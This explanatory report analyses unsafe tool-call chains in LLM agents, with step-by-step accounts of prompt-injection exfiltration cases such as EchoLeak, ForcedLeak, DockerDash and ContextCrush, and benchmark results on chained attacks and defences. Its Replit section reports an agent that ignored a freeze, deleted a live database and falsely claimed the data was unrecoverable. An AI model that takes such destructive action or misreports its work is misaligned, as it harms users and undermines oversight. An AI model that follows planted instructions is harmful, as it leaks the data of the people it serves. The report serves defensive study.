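None of the eight recommendations restricts who can turn off a check, either. Even if a company follows the advice on approving payments, an employee could still start the agent in a mode that skips approval.

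Least privilege can sometimes break a chain completely by removing the sink. Velida's agent answers questions about his health data with 12 read-only tools. They share one permitted network destination, and each date-range request can cover at most 365 days. An attacker who took control of the agent could make it read data, but its tools couldn't delete that data or send it to another address. The invoice agent can't rely on this approach because it has to read documents from outsiders and then make payments.

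Velida counts five of the eight mitigations as fully in place and three as partial: the central policy check, the limit on calls per session and the logging. He validates arguments inside each tool rather than centrally, which he considers enough for a personal project but not for an agent that can change databases, since every tool's developer would have to remember to add the checks. His log records which tools the agent called but not the arguments.

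### How useful is the category?

A shared name makes it easier to connect incidents, controls and research. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an incident involving Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, as an example of ASI02. A company with a similar problem can look up ASI02 to find a list of mitigations. It can also use the category to organise a review, for example by checking what limits apply to each agent's use of destructive tools.

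The ASI02 code is less reliable as a product label. Microsoft lists building agents from predefined actions as one of its controls for ASI02. This keeps unexpected tools out, but reading a customer list and sending an email could both be predefined actions. A buyer would still need to find out whether the product checks how the permitted actions combine.

A more basic objection is that ASI02 combines three different problems: attacks, honest mistakes and excess privilege. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02*, another vendor's guide, splits the entry into unintentional misuse, such as deleting the wrong folder, and exploitation by an attacker. Its example of exploitation is a malicious MCP server, which the early draft would have placed under ASI04.

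OWASP's reviewers raised similar concerns during drafting. One asked whether giving an email summariser permission to delete messages was just a permissions problem. The respondent agreed that it was, but defended including it as one of the biggest issues with tool use. A reviewer also asked about a case with no attacker, in which an agent picks up incorrect information and so enters the wrong income figure in a company's accounts.

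The remedies differ. Resistance to planted instructions helps against an attacker, but not when an employee gives an ambiguous order. A clear preview and an undo function help with honest mistakes, but an attacker may be able to copy the data before anyone undoes the action. The remedy for unneeded permissions is to remove them.

Still, the harness often can't identify which of these problems is behind a call. The requests that destroyed the only copy of the patent application could have come from an attacker or from three well-meaning colleagues. A rule against deleting the last copy of a document would have prevented the loss in either case. Grouping the causes together is therefore useful for choosing limits on dangerous actions, but much less useful for deciding what to repair after an incident.

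An incident record can deal with this by adding the cause and the state of the relevant check, as in "ASI02, honest mistake, content check missing" or "ASI02, planted instruction, approval switched off by a user".

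## What has gone wrong in practice?

Most documented cases of unsafe composition are demonstrations by security researchers, who reported the flaws to vendors before publishing them. Of the seven cases below, five are such demonstrations, one is a real attack that failed because of a coding error, and one is an accident. The Nx compromise led to real thefts, but that malware could have searched for secrets without an agent.

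The cases also differ in how much composition mattered. One test is whether a single overpowered tool could have done the damage alone. If so, restricting that tool is simpler than adding a rule about chains of tool calls.

### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain some of this material by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the chain from public information:

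1. An outsider sends an email with instructions disguised as ordinary business text. This is the source.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about internal work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes an answer that includes the web address of an image, with confidential data inside the address.
4. The employee's application requests the image in order to display it, and the request carries the data to the outsider. This is the sink.

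The employee didn't have to click on anything. The last step wasn't a tool call, so a harness that checked only tool calls would have missed it.

Three checks failed, and Reddy and Gujral call these failures bypasses, although all three checks ran. A classifier that scans for prompt injection missed the instructions because they read like a request to the human recipient. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed links written in one particular way. A policy on which sites could supply images allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, so the data went through the approved Teams address to a different one.

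Copilot did not check where content came from. Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack would have failed if Copilot never used email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. They acknowledge that separating outside content in this way could make Copilot ignore some relevant information. They did not reproduce the attack or test their proposed defences.

EchoLeak is a strong example of composition. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so an outside attacker had to combine its ordinary abilities to read mail, read files and display images. Removing any one of them would have broken this chain.

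Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. The company reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and NVD rated it 7.5, but these scores estimate potential rather than actual harm.

Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from a production AI system. But *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar chain in the same product from February 2024, using a flaw that Microsoft fixed that July. It also started with an email, searched the user's inbox and put the results into a link, which the user then had to click. EchoLeak's main novelty was therefore that it worked without a click.

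A related flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could lead the agent to search the inbox, put what it found into a web address, and visit that address. The request came from the agent's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or their company's computer monitoring. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the case is not evidence of a campaign against real victims. But the lack of reported victims is weak evidence that there were none, because a victim could easily fail to notice such a leak.

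ForcedLeak followed the same pattern in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. Many companies put a Salesforce form on their websites that turns a visitor's enquiry into a sales lead in the customer database. Researchers at Noma Security placed instructions in the form's description field (The Hacker News, 2025). When an employee asked the agent to process the new lead, the agent also followed those instructions, looking up other leads' details and sending them out in a request for an image.

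The agent read the visitor's text from the database as part of a company record, so a rule that treated all company records as trusted would have accepted it. To catch the problem, Salesforce would have had to label the text as untrusted when the visitor submitted the form and keep that label in the database.

Salesforce had a list of approved sites, but it included a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired. Anyone could buy that domain for about $5. The check ran, but it approved a domain it should have blocked because the list was out of date.

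Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. By 8 September, Salesforce had recovered the domain and begun enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Salesforce described the list as protection against data leaving "after a successful prompt injection". The fix therefore doesn't rely on the agent resisting every planted instruction, but someone must keep the list current for it to work.

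ForcedLeak also depended on composition, because the form couldn't read the database and a lookup alone would have shown the records only to an employee. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim's research team, called it a variant of EchoLeak and predicted more such flaws in agents that retrieve documents. Aim works in this field and has an interest in the prediction, but two chains with the same structure in unrelated products support it.

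### DockerDash and ContextCrush

The next two flaws, both found by Noma, involve material that developers download as part of their work.

Docker packages software into images that other people can download and run, and an image's publisher can attach labels describing it. Docker's assistant, Ask Gordon, read these labels and could pass requests to an MCP gateway, which ran tools. In the DockerDash flaw, Ask Gordon treated an instruction in a label as a request and passed it to the gateway, which carried it out. No component validated the label, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *DockerDash Exposes AI Supply Chain Weakness In Docker's Ask Gordon*.

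Each component relied on the one before it. According to The Hacker News (2026), the gateway treated the instruction as a standard request from a trusted source, and the tool then ran with the user's Docker privileges. The gateway had no way to distinguish a user's request from one that came from an image's publisher. Any check of the request's origin would have had to start when Ask Gordon read the label.

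The result depended on how the developer used Docker:

- **Command line and cloud:** The tool could run commands, so the publisher of a malicious image could run code on the developer's system. This is the pattern in which untrusted text becomes code, but it is a weak example of composition. A tool that can run commands with the user's full privileges is dangerous after any bad instruction, and restricting it would have removed most of the risk.
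- **Docker Desktop:** Ask Gordon had only read-only permissions there, so it could not change anything. It could still collect details of the developer's system and include them in an outgoing request. This is a better example, because the reading tools were harmless until their results could leave the computer.

Noma reported the flaw on 17 September 2025, and Docker released a fix on 6 November. Ask Gordon no longer displays images from addresses that users supply, which removes one way for data to leave. It also asks for confirmation before it runs any MCP tool. Docker's *Meet Gordon* describes a later version in which every action needs explicit approval and permissions reset at the end of the session. Requiring approval adds a check that was missing before, but its value depends on how carefully users read the prompts.

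The ContextCrush flaw affected Context7, an MCP server run by Upstash that gives coding agents up-to-date documentation for software libraries. Developers had downloaded it more than 8 million times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. Context7 had a feature for adding custom instructions, which it delivered to agents without checking for malicious content.

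Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* outlines an attack that chains several tool calls. A developer asks for help with code, and the agent retrieves documentation that contains hidden instructions. The agent then reads files on the developer's computer and posts their contents in an online issue thread the attacker controls. Meanwhile, the developer sees what looks like ordinary coding help.

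This is one of the clearest examples of composition, because the documentation server couldn't read the developer's files and the tool that read them couldn't publish anything. Only the host application could connect the three steps. Context7 could have removed the instructions, but the agent would still have been exposed to the next compromised source of documentation.

The same instructions could also make the agent delete files, according to VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*. This is a weaker example of unsafe tool composition, because once the agent had read the instructions, it would have needed only one tool with permission to delete files.

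Infosecurity Magazine called the flaw critical, but VulnCheck rated it 6.4, or medium. The detailed rating helps explain the difference, because it lists no damage to Context7 itself but potentially high damage to the systems connected to it. A company that ranks repairs by the headline score could therefore underestimate a tool that is dangerous only in combination with others. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026) reproduces the public record, which dates from August 2026 and lists every version up to 2.1.2 as affected.

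### Coding agents in automated repositories

Many software projects have a coding agent that starts automatically when an outsider submits a bug report or a proposed change. Nobody reviews each step, and the agent may run in an environment that contains the project's passwords or access tokens. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested such agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports the findings, which were published in July 2026.

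In Anthropic's case, the harness approved a command because it looked safe, and a later step published the command's output on the project's public page by default. Meged said that "neither decision is wrong alone", but together the two steps exposed secrets.

The approval step covered what the command would do but not who would later read its output. A command that only reads data is usually safe if the output stays private, but it causes a leak if the next step publishes everything. The harness lacked a check between the command's result and the public page, where it could have looked for secrets or blocked any output from a sensitive location.

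Anthropic patched the flaw several times and paid Meged a bounty each time, but he kept finding other ways to exploit it. The last one needed no connection to an attacker's server and left nothing in the logs. Meged did not consider the patches careless, since each one closed the specific hole he had reported. He argues that the harness should recheck whether data is safe when a later step uses it, because an earlier judgment may no longer hold.

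The harness in Google's Gemini CLI did not enforce a restriction that the operator had configured. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) rates the related advisory 10.0, the maximum severity score. Even so, this is a weaker example of composition than the Anthropic case, because properly enforcing one rule might have stopped the attack. It is more like the August 2026 flaws in which harnesses accepted forged calls and approvals.

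In OpenAI's Codex, one stage of an automated job could leave text in a shared workspace, and a later stage would trust that text without checking where it came from. OpenAI tightened its own repository workflows and documented the file involved as untrusted input, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*. Other projects with a similar setup have to apply that advice themselves.

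Meged's company builds agents that test other systems for weaknesses, so it benefits from attention to this kind of problem. But all three vendors made changes in response, which supports the basic findings.

### Amazon Q, an attack that failed

In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into an official release of the Amazon Q extension, which adds Amazon's coding assistant to the Visual Studio Code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the problem to an access token with more permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

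Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* describes malicious code that was meant to start the Amazon Q command-line agent whenever a developer opened the Amazon Q extension. Help Net Security reports that the code was meant to instruct the agent to wipe the computer's files and the user's AWS resources. A syntax error prevented the code from calling the agent, and AWS found that the code had made no changes to any customer's environment.

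Two checks should have stopped this earlier, but the limits on the token failed and the change to the repository was not effectively reviewed before release. Customers had little chance of catching it because the extension came from AWS, so it would have passed both a list of approved sources and a signature check. AWS revoked the token, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and told customers to stop using the old version.

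Amazon Q, which OWASP cites as an example of tool misuse, is a weak example of unsafe composition. The relevant chain was in the release process, where one stage passed code to the next without adequate review. If the agent had started, it would have needed only one tool that could run deletion commands to do the damage. A check that examined each command separately would also have flagged the instructions as dangerous.

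Help Net Security's summary of Noma's research groups Amazon Q with Replit among patterns that "do not need an attacker at all". But according to AWS, an attacker inserted the code in the Amazon Q incident.

### Replit, an accident

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning nobody was supposed to change the live system. According to Fortune (2025), when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked after some database queries came back empty.

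Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and called this "unacceptable". The agent's explanation is much less reliable. A language model can generate a plausible reason for its actions that is not the real cause, and this agent had already told Lemkin, falsely, that he could not restore the data. LatestLY quotes a later post in which he wrote that the restoration had worked.

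The freeze appears to have been an instruction to the agent, not a rule that the platform enforced. If the platform had enforced it, the deletion command should have failed whatever the model decided to do. The missing check in the software was the more important fault, though one could also call this a bypass because the agent ignored an instruction to get human approval first.

Masad's main fix was to separate development databases from production ones automatically, so that an agent working on a test version has no route to the live data. Replit also improved its restoration system and began work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. According to NDTV, Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised to investigate what had happened.

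The Replit incident is the weakest example of tool composition among these cases. If empty results did prompt the deletion, one call influenced the next, but a single tool with permission to change the production database was enough to cause the loss. A per-call rule blocking production changes during a freeze would have prevented it.

The Stack considered the episode overblown, partly because Lemkin had accepted the agent's claim about the backup. The data survived, so the harm was small. Still, a less persistent user might have believed the agent and given up on recovering the records. Anyone dealing with a failed chain should check the state of the system directly and not rely on the agent's account.

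### How the cases compare

None of the five demonstrations required a user to switch off a check, but explicit bypasses may still be common. Researchers usually want to show that a product is unsafe with its protections on, because a vendor could dismiss an attack that works only after the user has disabled them. Noma found three of the five, so the list also partly reflects one company's choice of targets.

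The table separates the two versions of DockerDash and includes only the Anthropic finding from the July 2026 research.

| Case | Source and sink | Missing or failed check | Outcome | Example of composition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Outsider's email; image request | Origin check missing; injection, link and image-site checks failed | Demonstration, no known exploitation | Strong |
| ForcedLeak | Website form; image request | Origin check missing; approved-site list out of date | Demonstration | Strong |
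| DockerDash, Desktop | Image label; outgoing request | Origin check and approval missing | Demonstration | Fairly strong |
| DockerDash, command line | Image label; command | Origin check and approval missing | Demonstration | Weak |
| ContextCrush | Library documentation; online issue thread | Content check missing at the server; origin check missing at the agent | Demonstration | Strong for the leak, weak for deletion |
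| Coding agent, July 2026 | Project secrets; public page | Check on output before publication missing | Secrets exposed to a researcher | Strong |
| Amazon Q | Malicious code in a release; deletion commands | Token limits failed; no effective review before release | Real attack, no damage | Weak |
| Replit | No outside source; production database | Enforced freeze and separate databases missing | Accident, data recovered | Very weak |

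## How common are unsafe chains, and how often do agents carry them out?

The cases above show that unsafe chains exist in real products, but seven selected cases can't show how common they are. Some researchers search applications to find out how often a set of tools contains an unsafe chain. Others test how often a model completes such a chain when someone steers it toward one. A high rate in one kind of study doesn't imply a high rate in the other, since a dangerous combination of tools does no harm if the model never uses it.

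### Searching applications for unsafe chains

Wu and colleagues made the most direct count with ChainFuzzer, the testing system they presented in March 2026. They ran it on the 20 open-source applications mentioned earlier, which include AutoGPT and LangChain.

ChainFuzzer starts by searching each tool's code for functions that run a system command, execute code, request a web address, fill in a template or query a database. It counts a tool as a sink only if the tool's input can affect what such a function receives, so a tool that always runs the same fixed command doesn't count. Of the 998 tools in these applications, 199 were sinks.

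The system then works backwards from each sink to the tools that could feed it, connecting tools directly or through carriers such as files. Many of these connections are possible but pointless, like passing a document summary to a tool that creates a database index. A language model discards chains that no realistic task would use, leaving 2,388 candidates.

ChainFuzzer confirms a candidate by making an agent run the chain, adding a harmful test input and checking whether that input reaches the sink. The agents in this study ran on GPT-5.1. Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 separate vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of the vulnerabilities (83%) needed more than one tool. ChainFuzzer found only 63 vulnerabilities with the chain search switched off. It took about 19 minutes on average to find the first vulnerability in an application.

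Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the candidate chains by hand, ten per application, and found that 183 (91.5%) were correct at every link. The check does not measure how many real chains the system missed.

Three features of the study affect how far the count of 302 can be generalised:

- It covers only five kinds of sink, and sending an email or deleting a file is not among them. The chain that destroyed the patent application would not have appeared in the results, and neither would an agent that emailed out a customer list.
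- For system commands, a vulnerability counted as confirmed once the test input influenced what reached the function that runs commands. Whether it could do serious damage there depends on how each company has set up the application.
- In 225 of the 365 cases, the harmful input came from the agent's own user. That is a serious problem for an agent on a company's servers, but much less so on a personal laptop, where the user can run commands anyway.

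The other 140 vulnerabilities started with outside content, such as a web page or a stored file. At least 77 of these must have needed more than one tool, because only 63 of all the vulnerabilities involved a single tool. The results don't include the exact number.

The applications were also chosen for their popularity and their ability to combine tools, so the "19 out of 20" figure describes well-known general-purpose agents. A small company agent with a dozen read-only tools could be much safer.

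### What surveys of MCP servers count

Several surveys cover far more tools than ChainFuzzer did, but most of them count flaws in individual tools or servers.

In October 2026, news reports described 253 vulnerabilities in 118 MCP servers. The original study, *ToFu* (2026), tested 3,405 tools from 273 repositories to find those that don't enforce their own stated limits. For example, a tool that is supposed to read files in one folder might also read files elsewhere. Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, notes that the study concerns violations by individual tools and did not confirm that every affected deployment was exploitable. The proportion of affected servers is high (118 of 273, or 43%), but it therefore doesn't measure unsafe composition.

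The result still matters for analysing chains, because security teams often rely on tools' descriptions to work out which tools can feed which others, and the study found that these descriptions can be wrong. According to Divya, the researchers also got six agent frameworks to run a tool call that the model had merely repeated from an attacker's text. The harness did not check where the call came from, and the flaws that Ingber and Ivgi presented in August had the same gap.

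Noma, the company behind three of the demonstrations described earlier, has also published a survey. One in four MCP servers opens agents to code execution, according to Help Net Security's headline about the research. This is a vendor's figure, and as stated it describes individual servers rather than combinations of them.

Another security company, Pynt, has estimated the risk of combining MCP servers. Golan Yosef of Pynt assessed more than 280 popular servers, and *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the estimated risk rose from 9% with one server to 92% with ten. If each server carried an independent 9% risk, ten would give about 61%. The higher figure would make sense if servers that are safe alone can be unsafe together. But the 92% is a calculated risk for sets of servers, not an observed rate of attacks on companies that use ten.

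Raw counts of possible flaws need particular caution because many may not be exploitable. *Hunt Them All* (Oliveira and Fiser) used AI to search over 19,000 MCP server repositories for vulnerabilities and judged only 4.1% of the flaws it identified to be exploitable. ChainFuzzer's 302 confirmed multi-tool vulnerabilities are therefore much better evidence than its 2,388 candidates.

### How often does an agent follow the chain?

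Wu and colleagues also measured how reliably they could make an agent follow a chain. The agent followed the intended chain in 27% of runs with their initial requests, and in 95% after the system revised those requests using records of what went wrong.

The harmful inputs showed a similar pattern. In trials on 100 previously confirmed vulnerabilities, the original inputs succeeded in 91 of 500 attempts (18%), while altered versions succeeded in 443 of 500 (89%). The model's own safeguards therefore stopped most of the original inputs but few of the altered ones, a difference that a single percentage for how often agents carry out unsafe chains would hide.

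*STAC*, the study with the patent application, examines persistent attackers in more detail. Li, He and colleagues released it in September 2025 and have since revised it. They built 483 cases in simulated settings such as banking, travel booking and office work. Each case is a chain of two to six tool calls in which every call but the last is meant to look harmless. Its main measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the agent carries out the harmful goal.

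The researchers tested agents based on eight models, including GPT-4.1 and several from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The attacker could make up to three requests for the final step, adapting each to the agent's last response. On average, the attack succeeded 80.0% of the time after one request and 91.2% after three. Seven of the eight agents ended above 90%, while Magistral-Small ended at 77.8%. The researchers attribute its lower score to limited ability, since it rarely refused. Explicit refusals stayed below 4% across all the agents.

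### What the 91.2% assumes

The attacker in *STAC* acts as the agent's user, so the results don't show how often a forged invoice or a malicious web page could produce the same chain. Li, He and colleagues left such attacks to future work.

The attacker also knows the environment in advance, including the available tools, the data and the initial state. An insider might know all this, but a stranger usually wouldn't. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 and real MCP tools for files and web browsing, the attacker started with only the tools' descriptions and had to discover the rest. The attack succeeded 35.5% of the time, but only 12.5% when the attacker also had to improvise the chain. This comparison used only 32 tasks, so the true value of the 35.5% rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

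A third assumption is that the early steps have already happened. The main test gave agents an invented history of those steps and measured whether they would take the last one. In a live attack, an agent would have had more opportunities to stop or choose a different tool.

The researchers argue that the invented history is realistic because an attacker could supply one to a harness that accepts earlier messages without checking them. The August flaws partly support this, since Amazon's harness accepted tool calls that a caller had written. But an attacker who can't forge a history would have to lead the agent through every step. The researchers acknowledge that a fully live test would help show how much this matters.

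Most of the harmful goals could be reached with one well-worded request. On 390 of the cases, full *STAC* attacks succeeded 95.1% of the time, while a single request for the same final goal, with no history, succeeded 72.8% of the time. The history therefore added about 22 points, less than the paper's emphasis on chains might suggest. Part of the 91.2% reflects a general willingness to do what users ask, which better reasoning about sequences would not necessarily change.

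These figures may also be imprecise. The 483 cases include only chains that the researchers had confirmed would run, which could favour easier attacks. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded, and no human validated its judgments. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

### Can instructions to the model prevent it?

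Li, He and colleagues tested five ways of warning the agent through its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1.

| Protection | Success after one request | Success after three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Marking the user's text to separate it from system instructions | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| A list of ten common failures to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
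| Summarising what the user has been trying to achieve overall | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weighing harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| ToolShield: safety notes drawn from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Instructing the model to weigh harms and benefits cut the attacker's initial success rate by 28.8 points, but by the third request the reduction had shrunk to 6.7 points. On three other models, the same instruction lowered the initial rate by only 8 to 14 points.

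ToolShield held up better, perhaps because its notes came from earlier attacks in the same environments. A company facing a new kind of attack wouldn't have notes that matched it so closely. Even with ToolShield's matched notes, the attack succeeded in 78.1% of cases.

Surprisingly, the attacker's final success rate fell by 7 to 10 points when the researchers showed it the exact wording of the four other protections. Without the wording, the attacker had continued an ordinary-looking conversation. With it, the attacker tried to argue its way past the instructions, which gave the agent new reasons for suspicion. A more capable attacker could know the wording and still keep the conversation natural, so this result doesn't show that publishing a defence makes it stronger.

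All five protections depend on the model to notice the problem and refuse. None adds a validation step in the harness, and the researchers did not test measures such as asking the user to confirm a destructive action.

### Two more benchmarks

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *STAC*, better compares single-message and multi-message requests. Its benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, takes 365 harmful tasks that a user could request in one message and spreads each over two to seven messages. The agents use real tools: a file system, a web browser, a database, the note-taking service Notion and a command line.

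Spreading the task across a series of requests raised the attack success rate by an average of 16 points across six models. The increase ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the goal was the same in both versions, this is fairly good evidence that agents are worse at judging a series of requests than a single one.

These tasks are weaker evidence about unsafe composition because only 30.4% of them, about 111, split the harmful goal into smaller steps. The rest hide the original instruction behind another name or inside a file and trigger it later, so a single call may cause all the harm. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the split tasks succeeded 69.4% of the time and the hidden ones 73.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

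A long conversation may in itself also make agents less careful. In a smaller test with 70 tasks, Li, Yu and colleagues inserted unrelated requests between the harmful ones, and the attacks succeeded more often as the conversation grew. An agent that works for hours on a mixed list of jobs could have the same weakness, even if no one is trying to exploit it.

This team also developed ToolShield, in which an agent tries out a new tool in a sandbox before deployment and writes safety notes for itself. The notes lowered the attack success rate by an average of 30 percentage points, and from 72% to 22% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent did not refuse any of 170 harmless tasks. The defence helped much less against *STAC*, which suggests that its benefit depends heavily on the attack, though the *STAC* team also tested a different model and an adapted form of the defence.

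The third benchmark, *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), includes tool chaining as one of five kinds of attack and lets the attacker adapt over as many as 20 turns. It compares tool chaining with intent hijacking, in which the attacker tries to persuade the agent to do the whole harmful task.

| Model | Persuasion | Tool chaining | Tool chaining with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 48.2% |
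| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 66.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |

Chaining succeeded more often than persuasion on every model, and the gap was largest for the models that best resisted persuasion. To confirm that the tasks were harmful, the researchers had checked that GPT-5.1 consistently refused them, but an agent based on GPT-5.1 completed 94.6% of the chained attacks. This fits the idea that models recognise a harmful request more easily than a harmful series of steps. However, the persuading attacker had at most seven turns, so the chaining attacker's extra turns could account for part of the gap.

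Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences designed for single attacks don't transfer reliably to long ones, but their figures are more mixed. Llama Guard, a classifier that screens prompts, roughly halved the success of tool chaining on three of the six models but barely affected persuasion on most of them. A success rate near 50% is still far too high for an agent that can make payments, but the reduction is larger than any the written instructions achieved against *STAC*.

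The three benchmarks also share methods and test material, so their results aren't independent. AgentLAB's tool-chaining attack extends the *STAC* method, and both draw on the same collections of simulated environments. MT-AgentRisk takes many of its tasks from *OpenAgentSafety*, which the *STAC* team used for its test with real tools. If these shared sources contain unusually easy targets, all the results could be too high.

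### Do newer models do better?

The models in these three benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not describe the agents that companies use now. *VATS* tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that prompt injections placed in a tool's error messages succeeded about three times as often as ordinary ones. Untrusted text can enter a chain through error messages, but the study measured whether the model obeys that text, not whether it completes a harmful series of permitted calls.

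Better resistance to prompt injection does not show that chaining has become safer. In AgentLAB's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, task injection attacks, which hide instructions in what the agent reads, succeeded 0% of the time, while tool chaining attacks succeeded 73.3% of the time. Anthropic's latest models could therefore still often carry out unsafe chains that begin with an ordinary user request, despite the very low injection success rates Anthropic has reported for them.

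A more capable model may be better at recognising where a series of requests is heading, but it is also less likely to fail halfway through. Magistral-Small did best on safety in *STAC* partly because it was the worst at completing the tasks. In MT-AgentRisk, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had similar scores for general capability, but attacks succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 79% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2's lower rate reflects specific work on safety.

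### Why the rates are not real-world frequencies

The tests differ in what the attacker knows, how many attempts it gets and what counts as a case.

| Test | Setting | Attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STAC*, main test | Simulated, with an invented history | Knows the tools and data, adapts up to three requests | 91.2% average |
| *STAC*, MCP test | Real file and browser tools | Starts with tool descriptions only | 35.5% for GPT-4.1 |
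| MT-AgentRisk | Real tools | Follows a series of requests written in advance | 51% for GPT-5.2, 89% for DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| AgentLAB, tool chaining | Simulated | Adapts over up to 20 turns | 73.3% to 96.3% |

Changing one of these conditions can alter the result more than changing the model. When the *STAC* team used MT-AgentRisk's method to write attacks for its own simulated environments, they succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 95.1% for *STAC* attacks. Reported averages can also differ for the same benchmark. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports 84% across six models on MT-AgentRisk without a defence, while Li, Yu and colleagues report averages of 68% to 74%, depending on the type of attack.

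Every case in these tests is an attack, so the rates measure how often an attack succeeds once it has started, when the tools make it possible and no effective check blocks it. Estimating how often a company would suffer harm also requires knowing how often attacks start and how often the harness or a person stops them.

Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a year, and one task in 100,000 is a serious attempt at an unsafe chain. Those ten attempts would lead to about nine harmful chains a year at a success rate of 91%, and three or four at 35%. If one task in 1,000 were an attempt, there would be about 910 or 350 harmful chains. The number of attempts matters far more in this example than the choice of benchmark, and none of these studies measures it.

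Attack rates also leave out accidents. *OpenAgentSafety* comes closer to covering them because its tasks include users with harmless intentions as well as malicious ones. It found unsafe behaviour in 49% to 73% of safety-vulnerable tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4 at the low end and o3-mini at the high end. But its designers chose those tasks because something could go wrong in them, so the figures don't apply to ordinary use. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code sessions used real work, but it too started with sessions that had already been flagged.

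## Which defences check the whole chain, and what do they cost?

A check on a single tool call lacks the history of the chain. The defences below supply that history by labelling data or recording earlier calls. Unlike the written warnings tested in *STAC*, they usually don't rely on the model to recognise an attack, because ordinary software decides whether to allow a call. One general rule can also cover chains that nobody listed in advance, which hand-built gates can't do.

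### Taint labels and how they combine

A taint label travels with data and marks it as untrusted or confidential. Denning set out the underlying theory in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), pointing out that most access controls governed who could open a file but not where its contents could go next.

In Denning's model, every piece of data has a label, and a rule determines where data with each label may go. Data computed from several inputs gets the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as every input's label. Labels that combine in this way form an ordered structure called a lattice. The combined label can be stricter than any single input's. For example, a summary of someone's medical and financial records may go only to a place cleared for both.

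Suppose an employee asks the invoice agent to compare the stationery supplier's latest invoice with the company's records and email the supplier about any mismatch. Each label has one part for trust and one for secrecy. The agent's context is everything the model has read so far.

| Step | Label on the new data | Label on the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
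| 1. `find_supplier` returns the company's record | Trusted, confidential | Trusted, confidential |
| 2. `read_invoice` returns text from the PDF | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, confidential |
| 3. The model proposes `send_email` | Untrusted, confidential | The harness blocks the call |

The model wrote the email after reading both documents, so the email inherits both documents' restrictions. A rule that allows only public data in outgoing email then blocks it, even if the text looks harmless.

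A rule that payments must depend only on trusted data would also have blocked a payment if the agent had proposed one. This rule stops payment of the forged invoice, but it also stops a genuine payment to the account in the company's own records, because the invoice might have influenced the model. Most of the later designs try to reduce this over-blocking.

Denning showed that if every operation obeys the rule, any sequence of those operations does too. The label carries the relevant history into each call, so a check on that call is enough. This holds only for the flows the model covers, which exclude covert channels such as a program's effect on how busy the computer is.

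Information can also leak through an agent's choice of whether to act. If the agent emails a supplier only when the company's bank balance is low, even a blank email reveals something about the balance. Denning called this an implicit flow, and it is much harder to control than direct copying of data.

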